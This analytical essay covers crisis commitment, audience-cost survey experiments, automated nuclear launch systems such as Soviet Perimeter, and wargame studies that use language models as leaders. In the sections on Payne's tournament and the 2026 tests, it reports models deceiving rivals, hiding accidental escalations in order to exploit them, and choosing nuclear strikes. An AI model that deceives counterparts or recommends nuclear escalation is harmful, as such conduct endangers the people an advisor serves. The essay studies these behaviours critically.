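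There were no fallen trees in the Copenhagen game, so Ben missed only Anna's demand by not looking. Suppose that in some rounds an accident had also wiped out the round's earnings for anyone who wasn't looking, while people who looked still averaged 31.2. Not looking would have remained the better choice until accidents happened in about a third of all rounds, because Ben could lose only one round's points. If each accident had lost him 1,000 points, looking would have become the better choice once accidents happened in about 1.4% of rounds. The experiment did not test whether people would notice that difference and take the blindfold off.

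### What backing down costs a leader

The audience costs of abandoning a public threat are hard to measure in real crises. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians are least likely to see the largest penalties. Political scientists have therefore described imaginary crises to members of the public and asked what they think of the president.

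Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, recruited 2,226 Americans online and told them all that one country had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and others read that the president had said the United States would stay out. The attack continued in every version, and the president then either sent troops or did not. The researchers avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and did not tell participants how the conflict ended.

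The experiment had six groups of about 370 respondents each. In two of the groups where the president changed course, respondents also read that the president had received new information about whether involvement was in the American interest, and that military experts agreed with the change.

| What the president said first | What the president did | New information? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
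| Will stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

Without new information, approval was 22 points lower for a president who made a threat and then stayed out than for one who never made the threat. Michael Tomz's 2007 experiment, which supplied the scenario, had found a 16-point penalty.

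For a rival, the more useful comparison is between the choices a president faces once the threat has failed. Sending troops brings 53% approval and backing out brings 29%, so the president has a 24-point reason to fight. A president who had promised to stay out would have had a 10-point reason to keep out of the conflict, since the figures are then 51% and 41%. So the threat reversed the political incentive, as the theory of tying hands says it should. (A real war would also bring casualties, which the respondents did not have to consider.)

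Backing out also raised the share of respondents who called the president incompetent by more than 30 percentage points. It had similar effects on the shares who thought that America's reputation had suffered and that other countries would be less likely to believe its promises and threats.

A preprint, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for abandoning a threat. But respondents were no less supportive of a president who sent troops after promising to stay out than of one who acted consistently. The 2015 experiment had found a 12-point penalty for that reversal. The replication had not been peer reviewed when it was posted, but the two studies suggest that people reliably dislike empty threats and are less bothered by inconsistency itself.

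Levy and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. The president's threat named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could easily tell that the president had broken it. But they may have understood the promise that "the United States will stay out" to mean "for now", and so assumed an exception it didn't state. A leader who wants to keep some flexibility might do so by wording a threat more loosely, though a rival could also notice the loose wording.

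The penalty may also depend on whether people wanted the threatened action. Casler and Clark, in *Trade Rage*, argue that tariff threats are unlikely to create audience costs, because citizens on average lose from higher tariffs and care more about their own finances. If voters would be glad to see a president drop a threat, making it does little to commit him to carrying it out.

### New information as an excuse

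In the 2015 experiment, new information raised approval for backing out from 29% to 65%, higher than the 51% for a president who said from the start that the country would stay out. Levy and colleagues conclude that respondents rewarded the president for changing course.

This reward may partly come from the experiment's design. Respondents in the 65% group had read that military experts agreed the country should stay out, and those in the 51% group had not. The 65% group may have approved of the president following expert advice. To find out whether people reward the reversal itself, researchers would have to add a scenario in which a president who never made a threat receives the same advice.

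Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had used the same kind of excuse in a 2012 experiment, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*. According to Levy and colleagues, 39% of respondents in that experiment approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, compared with 33% for one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant. Together, the two experiments give good reason to think that new information can cancel the penalty for backing down, but much weaker reason to think it leaves a leader better off than if he had never made the threat.

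The excuse combined new intelligence with the agreement of military experts, so it is also unclear which part people were responding to. Levy and colleagues tested the two separately in a follow-up survey. Each reduced the penalty, and new intelligence reduced it slightly more.

In the main experiment, the researchers stated as fact that the president had received new information. Real leaders have to persuade people that they have such information, often while opponents accuse them of losing their nerve. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested something closer to an unsupported excuse. They ran their experiment between the 2016 presidential election and the inauguration, and varied whether the leader who made a threat and backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president.

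Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. But both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Democrats accepted this justification from Trump even though they doubted his credibility. The phrase gives no new information about the crisis, and any leader can use it at any time.

### How an easy excuse weakens a threat

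These results are encouraging for a leader who meets an unforeseen development. If Anna promises the public she will drive straight and then steers around a fallen tree, they will probably forgive her. Nobody has to foresee the tree and write an exception for it, because the public can judge the reason when it arises.

But Ben can also expect the public to be forgiving. Suppose he believes there is a probability *r* that a president who has made a threat will have an acceptable reason to back out. Using the 2015 figures, the president's average approval would then be (29 + 36*r*)% after backing out and 53% after fighting. At *r* = 0.5, backing out averages 47%, so the political advantage of fighting is 6 points, down from 24 at *r* = 0. It disappears once *r* reaches two-thirds.

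On a more cautious reading of the experiment, new information only restores the 51% the president would have had by staying out from the start. The incentive to fight is then 13 points at *r* = 0.5 and falls to 2 points if an excuse is certain to be available. On either reading, a threat binds much less when excuses are easy to find.

How much this matters depends on whether the president can make up the excuse. If presidents could cite only real developments that outsiders could check, *r* would be no higher than the chance of such a development, and the threat would lose little force in ordinary circumstances. But governments control most of the intelligence they cite, and the result from Evers and colleagues suggests that people may not require any intelligence to accept the excuse. Still, a bare appeal to the national interest reduced the penalty without necessarily removing it, so a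 leader with a real and checkable reason may face a smaller penalty for backing down than one without.

In the 2015 experiment, new information did more to restore respondents' view of the president's competence and the country's reputation than to restore their confidence that other countries would believe American promises and threats. An excuse that satisfies voters may therefore leave a rival less likely to believe the next threat.

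But these respondents were guessing how foreigners would react, and they were not typical Americans. In the 2015 sample, 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of all adults. Rating an imaginary president is also different from voting a real one out of office. Levy and colleagues call for research on how leaders and foreign adversaries think about audience costs, since their behaviour is central to the theory.

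### Handing the threat to a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a leader could make a nuclear threat more believable by giving a computer control of the weapons. Attacking a country that can strike back with nuclear weapons would be close to suicidal, so a rival may well doubt that any human would give the order. Automation could remove some of that doubt, because a computer is unaffected by approval ratings and will not hold back unless somebody has programmed it to.

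To test this, they presented British respondents with a crisis set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. The researchers chose Russia partly because it has made nuclear threats before and once built Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system.

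One group read that Putin would make the final decision. A second group read that he had also announced a fully automatic response, in which a computer would make that decision. Artificial intelligence would launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the second also read that the automatic system was switched on.

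Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one that Putin controlled.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Text gives a computer the final decision | Yes | No | No |
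| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both threats |
| Support for a NATO attack | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In Study 1, 20% of respondents strongly opposed attacking the Russian forces when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled it. Even so, 42% to 47% supported an attack, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some of these supporters felt bound by Britain's promise to defend Estonia and others thought Russia was bluffing. The automated threat was therefore somewhat more effective, but far from irresistible, unlike the weapon in *Dr. Strangelove*.

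The researchers had also expected the automated threat to provoke a longer-term reaction, such as more support for military spending or less for nuclear disarmament, but they found no significant difference in Study 1. Fear of Russia was already high and support for disarmament already low after any nuclear threat, so automation may not have been able to change either much further. A country that automated its weapons might still provoke its rivals into automating theirs, and support for more military spending would be a poor measure of that.

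### Credibility or fear of accidents?

In Study 1, the respondents' fear of accidents makes the result on credibility harder to interpret. To measure credibility, respondents were asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and automation raised their answers by 12.3 points. But automation also raised their answers by a little over 13 points when they were asked whether Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO held back.

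A threat deters an attack by making attacking more dangerous than holding back. Suppose people think there is a 40% chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Attacking then adds 20 points of risk. If automation raises the first figure to 52% and the second to 33%, attacking adds only 19 points. Automating the threat has then made the crisis more dangerous without giving NATO any more reason to hold back.

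The two questions may not be precise enough for such a subtraction, and averages can hide differences between people. But if people expected an automatic system to go off by mistake, their estimate of nuclear use after an attack would rise even if they were no more convinced that Russia would carry out its threat. Some of the 12.3 points could therefore reflect fear of accidents rather than greater credibility.

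Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of accidents might itself persuade the target to give way. This makes sense if giving way would get the system switched off. In the scenario, though, Putin does not offer to switch it off, so NATO could let Russia keep Estonia and still face the system. Respondents may have assumed that the danger would pass, or may just have wanted to avoid a frightening situation.

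The wording gave participants reason to expect mistakes. Putin's original threat was to respond to the use of missiles or aircraft against his forces in Estonia, but the automatic system could also respond to a deployment of strike aircraft, which might fall short of an attack. The two versions therefore differed in their trigger as well as in who decided. A future study could give Putin and the computer the same trigger, which would show more clearly how much removing human control matters.

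A real increase of 13 points in the risk of an accidental launch would also be terrible for the threatener, and is far above the 0.3% that Anna could tolerate when a crash meant a loss of 1,000. Members of the public have no special knowledge of how often such systems fail, so a government cannot use their answers to estimate its own risk. But the answers suggest that an opponent may see an automated threat as both dangerous and unreliable.

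### Leaving out the final decision

Schwartz and Horowitz worried that Study 1 might have exaggerated the effect of automation by stressing that a computer had the final say, since a real system might have an override. In Study 2 they removed the sentence that stressed this, along with the matching one about Putin. The automated threat still seemed more credible. The difference in support for an attack was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

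An automated threat seems to gain credibility even without an explicit statement that a computer will decide, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a human able to intervene. But Study 2 did not tell respondents that anyone could stop the launch, and many may have assumed that nobody could. The study also can't show that omitting the statement weakened the effect on support, because an effect can be significant in one study and not in another by chance alone.

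To measure how much an override weakens an automated threat, researchers would need to compare a system that nobody can stop with one that has a visible override, and to vary who can use the override and when. If Putin could use the override whenever he liked, the threat might be little stronger than his word. If the override worked only when several independent sensors showed a false alarm, the threat might keep much more of its force. These are guesses from the theory, and the British experiments do not settle them.

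### Why members of Parliament were different

Study 3 used the wording from Study 2, but each of the 117 MPs read both threats, in random order, because the sample was too small to divide. On average, they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons after a NATO attack at about 39% for both threats. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten MPs.

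It is odd that the automated threat made the MPs more cautious if they did not think it more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. Someone who fears the worst outcome may prefer to back down when the odds are harder to judge, even if their best guess has not changed.

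They also suggest that MPs may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if Russia had done something unprecedented. This resembles the excuse in the American experiments. Learning that a computer now controls the weapons would give British politicians new information, which might release them from a public commitment to defend Estonia. On this account, the automated threat works partly by giving its targets a respectable reason to back down.

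The study did not test either explanation. Showing both threats to the same people may also have drawn attention to the contrast between them, although earlier work cited in the study supports this kind of design. The MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents, so fear of accidents explains their caution less easily than it might explain the public's.

The conflicting results on credibility matter because MPs are closer than the public to the people who would have to respond to such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this somewhat limits the incentive to automate nuclear weapons, but they note that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. The public studies give good evidence that removing human control can make a threat seem more likely to end in nuclear use, but the study of MPs does not support this. Only the first public study and the study of MPs found a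 significant effect on willingness to give way.

### Believing that the system is on

In all three studies, respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was active. This removed one of the hardest problems for anyone making an automated threat, which is getting a rival to believe it. In a real crisis, a rival might wonder whether the system existed, whether anyone had switched it on, and whether Putin had kept a secret way to stop it, because Putin would have a strong reason to claim he had given up control while keeping it.

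If a rival thought the claim had only an even chance of being true and simply averaged the two possibilities, the 12.3-point increase in Study 1 would shrink to about 6 points. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that even an uncertain claim could add some credibility, and suggest that a government could strengthen it by demonstrating the system or making public and private statements. Their experiments do not measure how well any of this would work. A public statement would also bring back the problem of audience costs, because a leader who later switched the system off could say he had received new information.

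## Simulated crises played by language models

The British surveys asked people how they would respond to a nuclear threat under a computer's control. Other researchers have simulated crises in which language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take the role of leaders. They record each model's choices and written reasons, and they can run a crisis many times and add an accident or a deadline.

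*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes an early wargame about machines in a crisis. The players were still human, and they commanded forces that included autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models run the governments of invented countries. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of those models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Both 2024 studies used models that are now well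 out of date. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, thought work of this kind also left too little room for reputation and learning, so he built a longer game.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having the better nuclear arsenal and the other the bigger army.

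On each turn, a player assesses the situation, forecasts its rival's next action, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. It picks the action from 30 verbal descriptions, each with a score that Payne assigned and the players do not see.

| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
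| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, a demonstration and a threat |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes of increasing size |
| 850 and 950 | A threat against the rival's cities, then a final warning |
| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres |

Both sides move at the same time. The side with the higher score gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side wins outright if it leads by 5 points. If neither side does, the one ahead at the time limit wins.

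The signal is a weak way to make a commitment because it doesn't bind the player, who can signal restraint and launch a strike in the same turn. The rival also sees the signal only after both have moved. (One passage in the paper describes it as a channel within the turn, which contradicts the detailed rules.) A signal can therefore influence only later turns, for instance by warning of what will happen if the rival attacks again. Payne finds support for Schelling's ideas in how often the models wrote about commitment and credibility. This shows familiarity with the concepts, but no player could actually bind itself.

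### Accidents that only one side knew about

When a player chose an action scored at 125 or more, the simulation could replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation low, medium or high. The simulation then told the player that the escalation was an accident, but showed its rival only the higher action.

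The 46 accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne set the odds of these accidents, so they were not strictly unforeseen, but they can still show what players do when events depart from their plans.

The simulation prompted players to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none of them did. In private they mostly discussed how to use the accident. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 saw a chance to seem like a madman who might escalate unpredictably. Claude suggested that an accident could cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment, because the rival might think both were part of one plan. Gemini, playing against itself, concluded that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to exploit that. But Claude also worried that one of its accidents had exposed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

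Staying silent about an accident made sense under these rules. An accident raised the player's score for the turn and so tended to gain it territory. The rival also had no way to check a claim of accident, which a player who had attacked on purpose could have made too.

Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After an accident on Claude's side, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude showed a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute other people's actions to their character and overlook their circumstances.

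This judgment seems a little harsh. In another of Payne's examples, Gemini complained that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is only about 1 in 450, so most of those escalations must have been deliberate. Claude exceeded its signals in well over half of its actions above 200, and a rival that assumed the worst would usually have been right. The simulation also labelled large gaps between signal and action as major escalations, and it kept the worst nuclear cases visible to the rival for ten turns or more.

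So the accidents don't show that the models couldn't recognise a mistake. They happened among players that often deceived each other and had no private channel like the one between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin. An admission might help a player more if it normally does what it says, but the tournament can't test this because no player admitted anything.

### The nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 did not choose

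Three actions in the tournament reached 1000 (all-out nuclear war). Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that described an enemy first strike as imminent. GPT-5.2 chose the final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in another, and the accident rule raised both to 1000. It had described the strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed territory.

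Payne takes this as a sign that GPT-5.2's training still restrained it under extreme pressure. That may be true, but the restraint left very little margin. Any accident at 950, the final warning, leads to 1000, all-out war, so choosing 950 meant a 5% to 15% chance of all-out war on that turn alone. From 725, an accident leads to 1000 only if it jumps three steps. If jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely, the chance was 1.7% to 5%.

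*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an internet forum, objects that accidents could only escalate an action, never de-escalate it. It also points out that both of GPT-5.2's accidents ended the game at once, so nobody can see how GPT-5.2 would have reacted. This matters for flexibility because a player who is free to change course on the next turn can't do so if the game has already ended.

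The critique also objects to Payne's comparison of the models. He writes that Claude never went to all-out war, whereas GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to. Without the accidents, GPT-5.2's count is also zero. Several footnotes in the paper also say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts the main text.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns, and the players knew this from the start. The table leaves out wins in games a model played against itself.

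| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly signalled restraint and then showed it, while its rivals took territory. With a deadline, it did much the same until time was running out. In a contest for mineral deposits, the side holding more territory on turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

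GPT-5.2's rivals kept expecting it to behave as it had earlier. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed 5. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won the game outright.

In another game, GPT-5.2 signalled 350 on turn 18 but chose only 80. On turn 19 Gemini decided that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose 725, which the accident rule raised to 1000. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 had also signalled 725, so its signal was accurate. Gemini could not see that signal until both had moved, and might well have ignored it anyway after the bluff on turn 18.

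A deadline is foreseeable, and Claude could have worked out that a rival about to lose everything on the last turn has little reason to hold back. Its mistake was to rely on a forecast from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover. A party that keeps its own options open can still lose by relying on an outdated forecast.

It is harder to say how much of the change was due to the deadlines, because Payne built them into particular scenarios. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included one in which defeat would destroy the regime and another in which players were told they could survive only through "decisive nuclear action". Such wording could push a model towards nuclear weapons even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges this problem in a footnote, but thinks time pressure is the likelier cause because each model behaved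 fairly consistently across scenarios.

The mineral contest is the best evidence for his view, because GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons there even though its text is milder. The paper also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained when nobody enforced the deadline. Those rounds would be a useful comparison, but the paper's list of games without deadlines does not include that scenario.

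The sample is also small. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If deadlines made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the six games, all three would fall in the deadline games one time in twenty. This result is suggestive, but Payne made many comparisons, and some would look this striking by chance. The next step would be to play each scenario many times, with and without a deadline.

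### Free to concede, but never conceding

No player chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action anyone took was returning to starting positions, which made up 6.9% of actions (45). Players who wanted to calm things down reduced the violence but did not give anything up.

Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than surrender in training, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept a defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and express their doubts in private,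 where models can't learn from them.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Territory goes to the side with the higher score, so a concession always loses more territory than staying at zero. The rules give no points for peace, and the two sides cannot sign an agreement. The scenarios also describe backing down as disastrous, for example because three allies are watching and would reconsider their security ties. A human player who wanted to win would probably avoid the concessions too, but this is untested because Payne did not have people play the same game.

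But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because the models did not always try to gain or keep territory. GPT-5.2 let itself lose slowly in every game without a deadline, and wrote that its rival was probably reading its restraint as weakness. Returning to the starting position also loses territory if the rival is advancing. Claude opened one first-strike game with that move because it doubted the report of an imminent attack. Gemini then reduced its own level of force, and Claude later won.

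Nothing bound the players to stand firm. They could choose any of the 30 actions on every turn, whatever they had signalled. The watching allies existed only in the text and had no effect on the score. Unlike Anna without her steering wheel, the players could back down, but they never backed down far enough to concede.

A rival may not be able to tell whether a player can't turn or won't. If Ben knew from experience that Anna never gives way, he would do well to swerve, even though she could swerve too. Unwillingness to concede can therefore bring some of the advantages of a commitment, as long as the rival knows about it and is more flexible. In Payne's games both sides refused to concede, so neither gained much from it.

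The remedies differ, though. A bound player needs a way out of its commitments. Payne's players could already abandon any position at any time for any reason, yet they did not make even a symbolic concession. A designer who keeps every commitment revocable therefore still has to find out whether an AI advisor would ever recommend revoking one.

### How often threats worked

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival reduced its level of force on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made only 34 and carried them out more reliably. Rivals reduced force after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's, so a reputation for following through does not seem to have made much difference.

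Actual nuclear use was no better at making rivals back off. They did so after 4 of 28 actions at 450 or above (14%), according to a table in the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 18%. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25%, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including alerts.

These figures don't show whether threats deterred anyone, because Payne does not report how often players reduced their level of force when nobody had threatened them. If they did so 10% of the time, a rate of 27% under threat would suggest that threats worked, but if they did so 40% of the time, it would suggest that threats made players less likely to reduce force.

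Payne also concludes that players gained credibility by acting rather than signalling, but one of his rules encourages this. When the simulation calculates territory, it counts threats at 850 and 950 only as much as an ordinary nuclear threat (350), unless one side has already used a nuclear weapon. A player that wanted its strongest threats to count fully therefore had a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first.

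Press coverage concentrated on a 95% figure. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says they threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Payne's paper gives 95% both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. But it counts every action at 450 or above as tactical use, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. The true share of games with a nuclear strike may therefore be somewhat lower, though it is surely still high.

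### Other tests from 2026

Two later studies included GPT-5.2 and got very different results from each other. Neither repeats Payne's tournament, because in both, the model makes a single decision and no opponent responds.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, described nine rounds of a confrontation and asked nine models to choose the last move. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons. They were already armed, and launching them would win the game with no possibility of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and the language. It did so even when it was far ahead and would have won anyway.

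This makes it doubtful that GPT-5.2 has a fixed rule against the highest step. It may have stopped at 950 in Payne's games because the rival could hit back. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic board game and told the model that its leadership expected it to win. Both may have made the model more likely to launch.

Claude's restraint also depended on language. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version than the one Payne used, launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When it was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. A government deciding when its advisor should stand firm would list military contingencies but probably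 wouldn't consider the language the advisor reasons in.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios. The part on escalation offered five answers, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation 58% of the time. Models will evidently pick a peaceful option when no rival is taking their territory and no one is scoring them.

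The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. With this much variation, a single game for each pairing and scenario is weak evidence of what a model would usually do, and Payne's tournament had few repeats. A principal who consults such an advisor once may also get a firmer or softer recommendation than the advisor would give if asked again.

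When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. They mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and seldom proposed anything entirely new. All 14 of the arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. Payne's list of 30 actions contains no such conditional offer. His players could attach conditions to a threat in their signals, but they would have had to make any concession on the list outright, without knowing what the rival would do in return.

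## Automatic systems in real use

Language models have commanded nuclear weapons only in simulations, but armed forces and financial firms have used simpler automatic systems for decades. Some of these systems encountered conditions their designers did not expect, and in several cases investigators could reconstruct, almost minute by minute, what the machines did and how the people watching could respond.

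### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union began operating Perimeter in 1985. Its designers wanted Soviet missiles to be able to retaliate even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Much of the public detail comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system and spoke to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. The table follows Thompson's (2009) account in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*.

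| Step | What happened | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A high official switched the system on in a crisis | A person |
| Detection | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | Preset rules |
| Contact check | After signs of an explosion, the system looked for working links to the General Staff. If it found them, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down | Preset rules |
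| Transfer | If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker | Preset rules |
| Launch | Those on duty could fire command missiles, which would radio launch orders to the surviving weapons | People |

Podvig (2025) describes an earlier safeguard in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the top political and military leaders sent a "preliminary command", which probably required them to agree in a conference call. The command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and found that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

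People therefore made the decisions at the beginning and end of the process. Soviet officials considered letting the reserve post launch automatically, but Podvig reports that the idea had too little support among the leaders and that the system never worked that way. Yarynich stressed to Thompson that the people in the bunker "can" launch, meaning they did not have to.

It is hard to say how much the bunker crew's discretion was worth. One mildly encouraging incident came in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. But those officers were working on an ordinary day and had good reason to think the order was a mistake. The bunker crew would have had nobody to ask, and the silence would have been part of the evidence that the country had been destroyed. Thompson asked Yarynich what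 he would have done in their place, and Yarynich said he did not know.

Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact protects against many single faults, but less well against faults that share a cause. An accidental detonation of a Soviet warhead near the General Staff's cables could have met both conditions without any attack. RAND treats a false indication of attack from this system as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

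### A threat that nobody announced

Perimeter could not deter the Americans unless they knew about it, and the Soviets kept it secret. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. The lead Soviet arms negotiator hadn't either. By Schelling's reasoning about unseen commitments, the secrecy looks like a blunder.

Yarynich and another former Soviet official told Thompson that the system's main purpose was instead to restrain their own side. From December 1983, with American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions. A leader who feared losing his chance to retaliate might launch on an ambiguous signal. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because retaliation would still be possible if the signal was real, and the system would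 stand down if it was a false alarm, such as a flock of geese. The German army's plan in 1914 lost value with every day of delay. Perimeter was supposed to keep retaliation from losing value in the same way, and this didn't require the Americans to know about it.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from insiders, one of whom was proud of having built the system. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, accept that Perimeter was meant to give leaders more time, but they think it also made an accident more likely to lead to nuclear war.

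The Soviets also feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they learned of it. For example, an attacker who knew about the contact check might try to kill the leaders while leaving their communication lines working, and the system would then shut down. A government could avoid this by announcing that such a system exists and hiding how it works, but its rival would then have to take much of the claim on trust. Respondents in the British surveys read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated threat, but a Soviet announcement would have had no such confirmation. Podvig notes that Western governments were sceptical when Moscow pledged in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first.

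One Soviet proposal would have made Perimeter a commitment of the kind Schelling described. Moscow would have activated the automatic mode in a threatening period and told its adversary so. The leaders rejected the proposal, which preserved their freedom to decide but gave up a possible deterrent.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, before Perimeter entered service, a computer at a satellite command centre near Moscow signalled that the United States had launched a missile. A few minutes later it signalled several more launches, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not see any launch in the satellite's pictures. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported to his superiors that the alarm was false.

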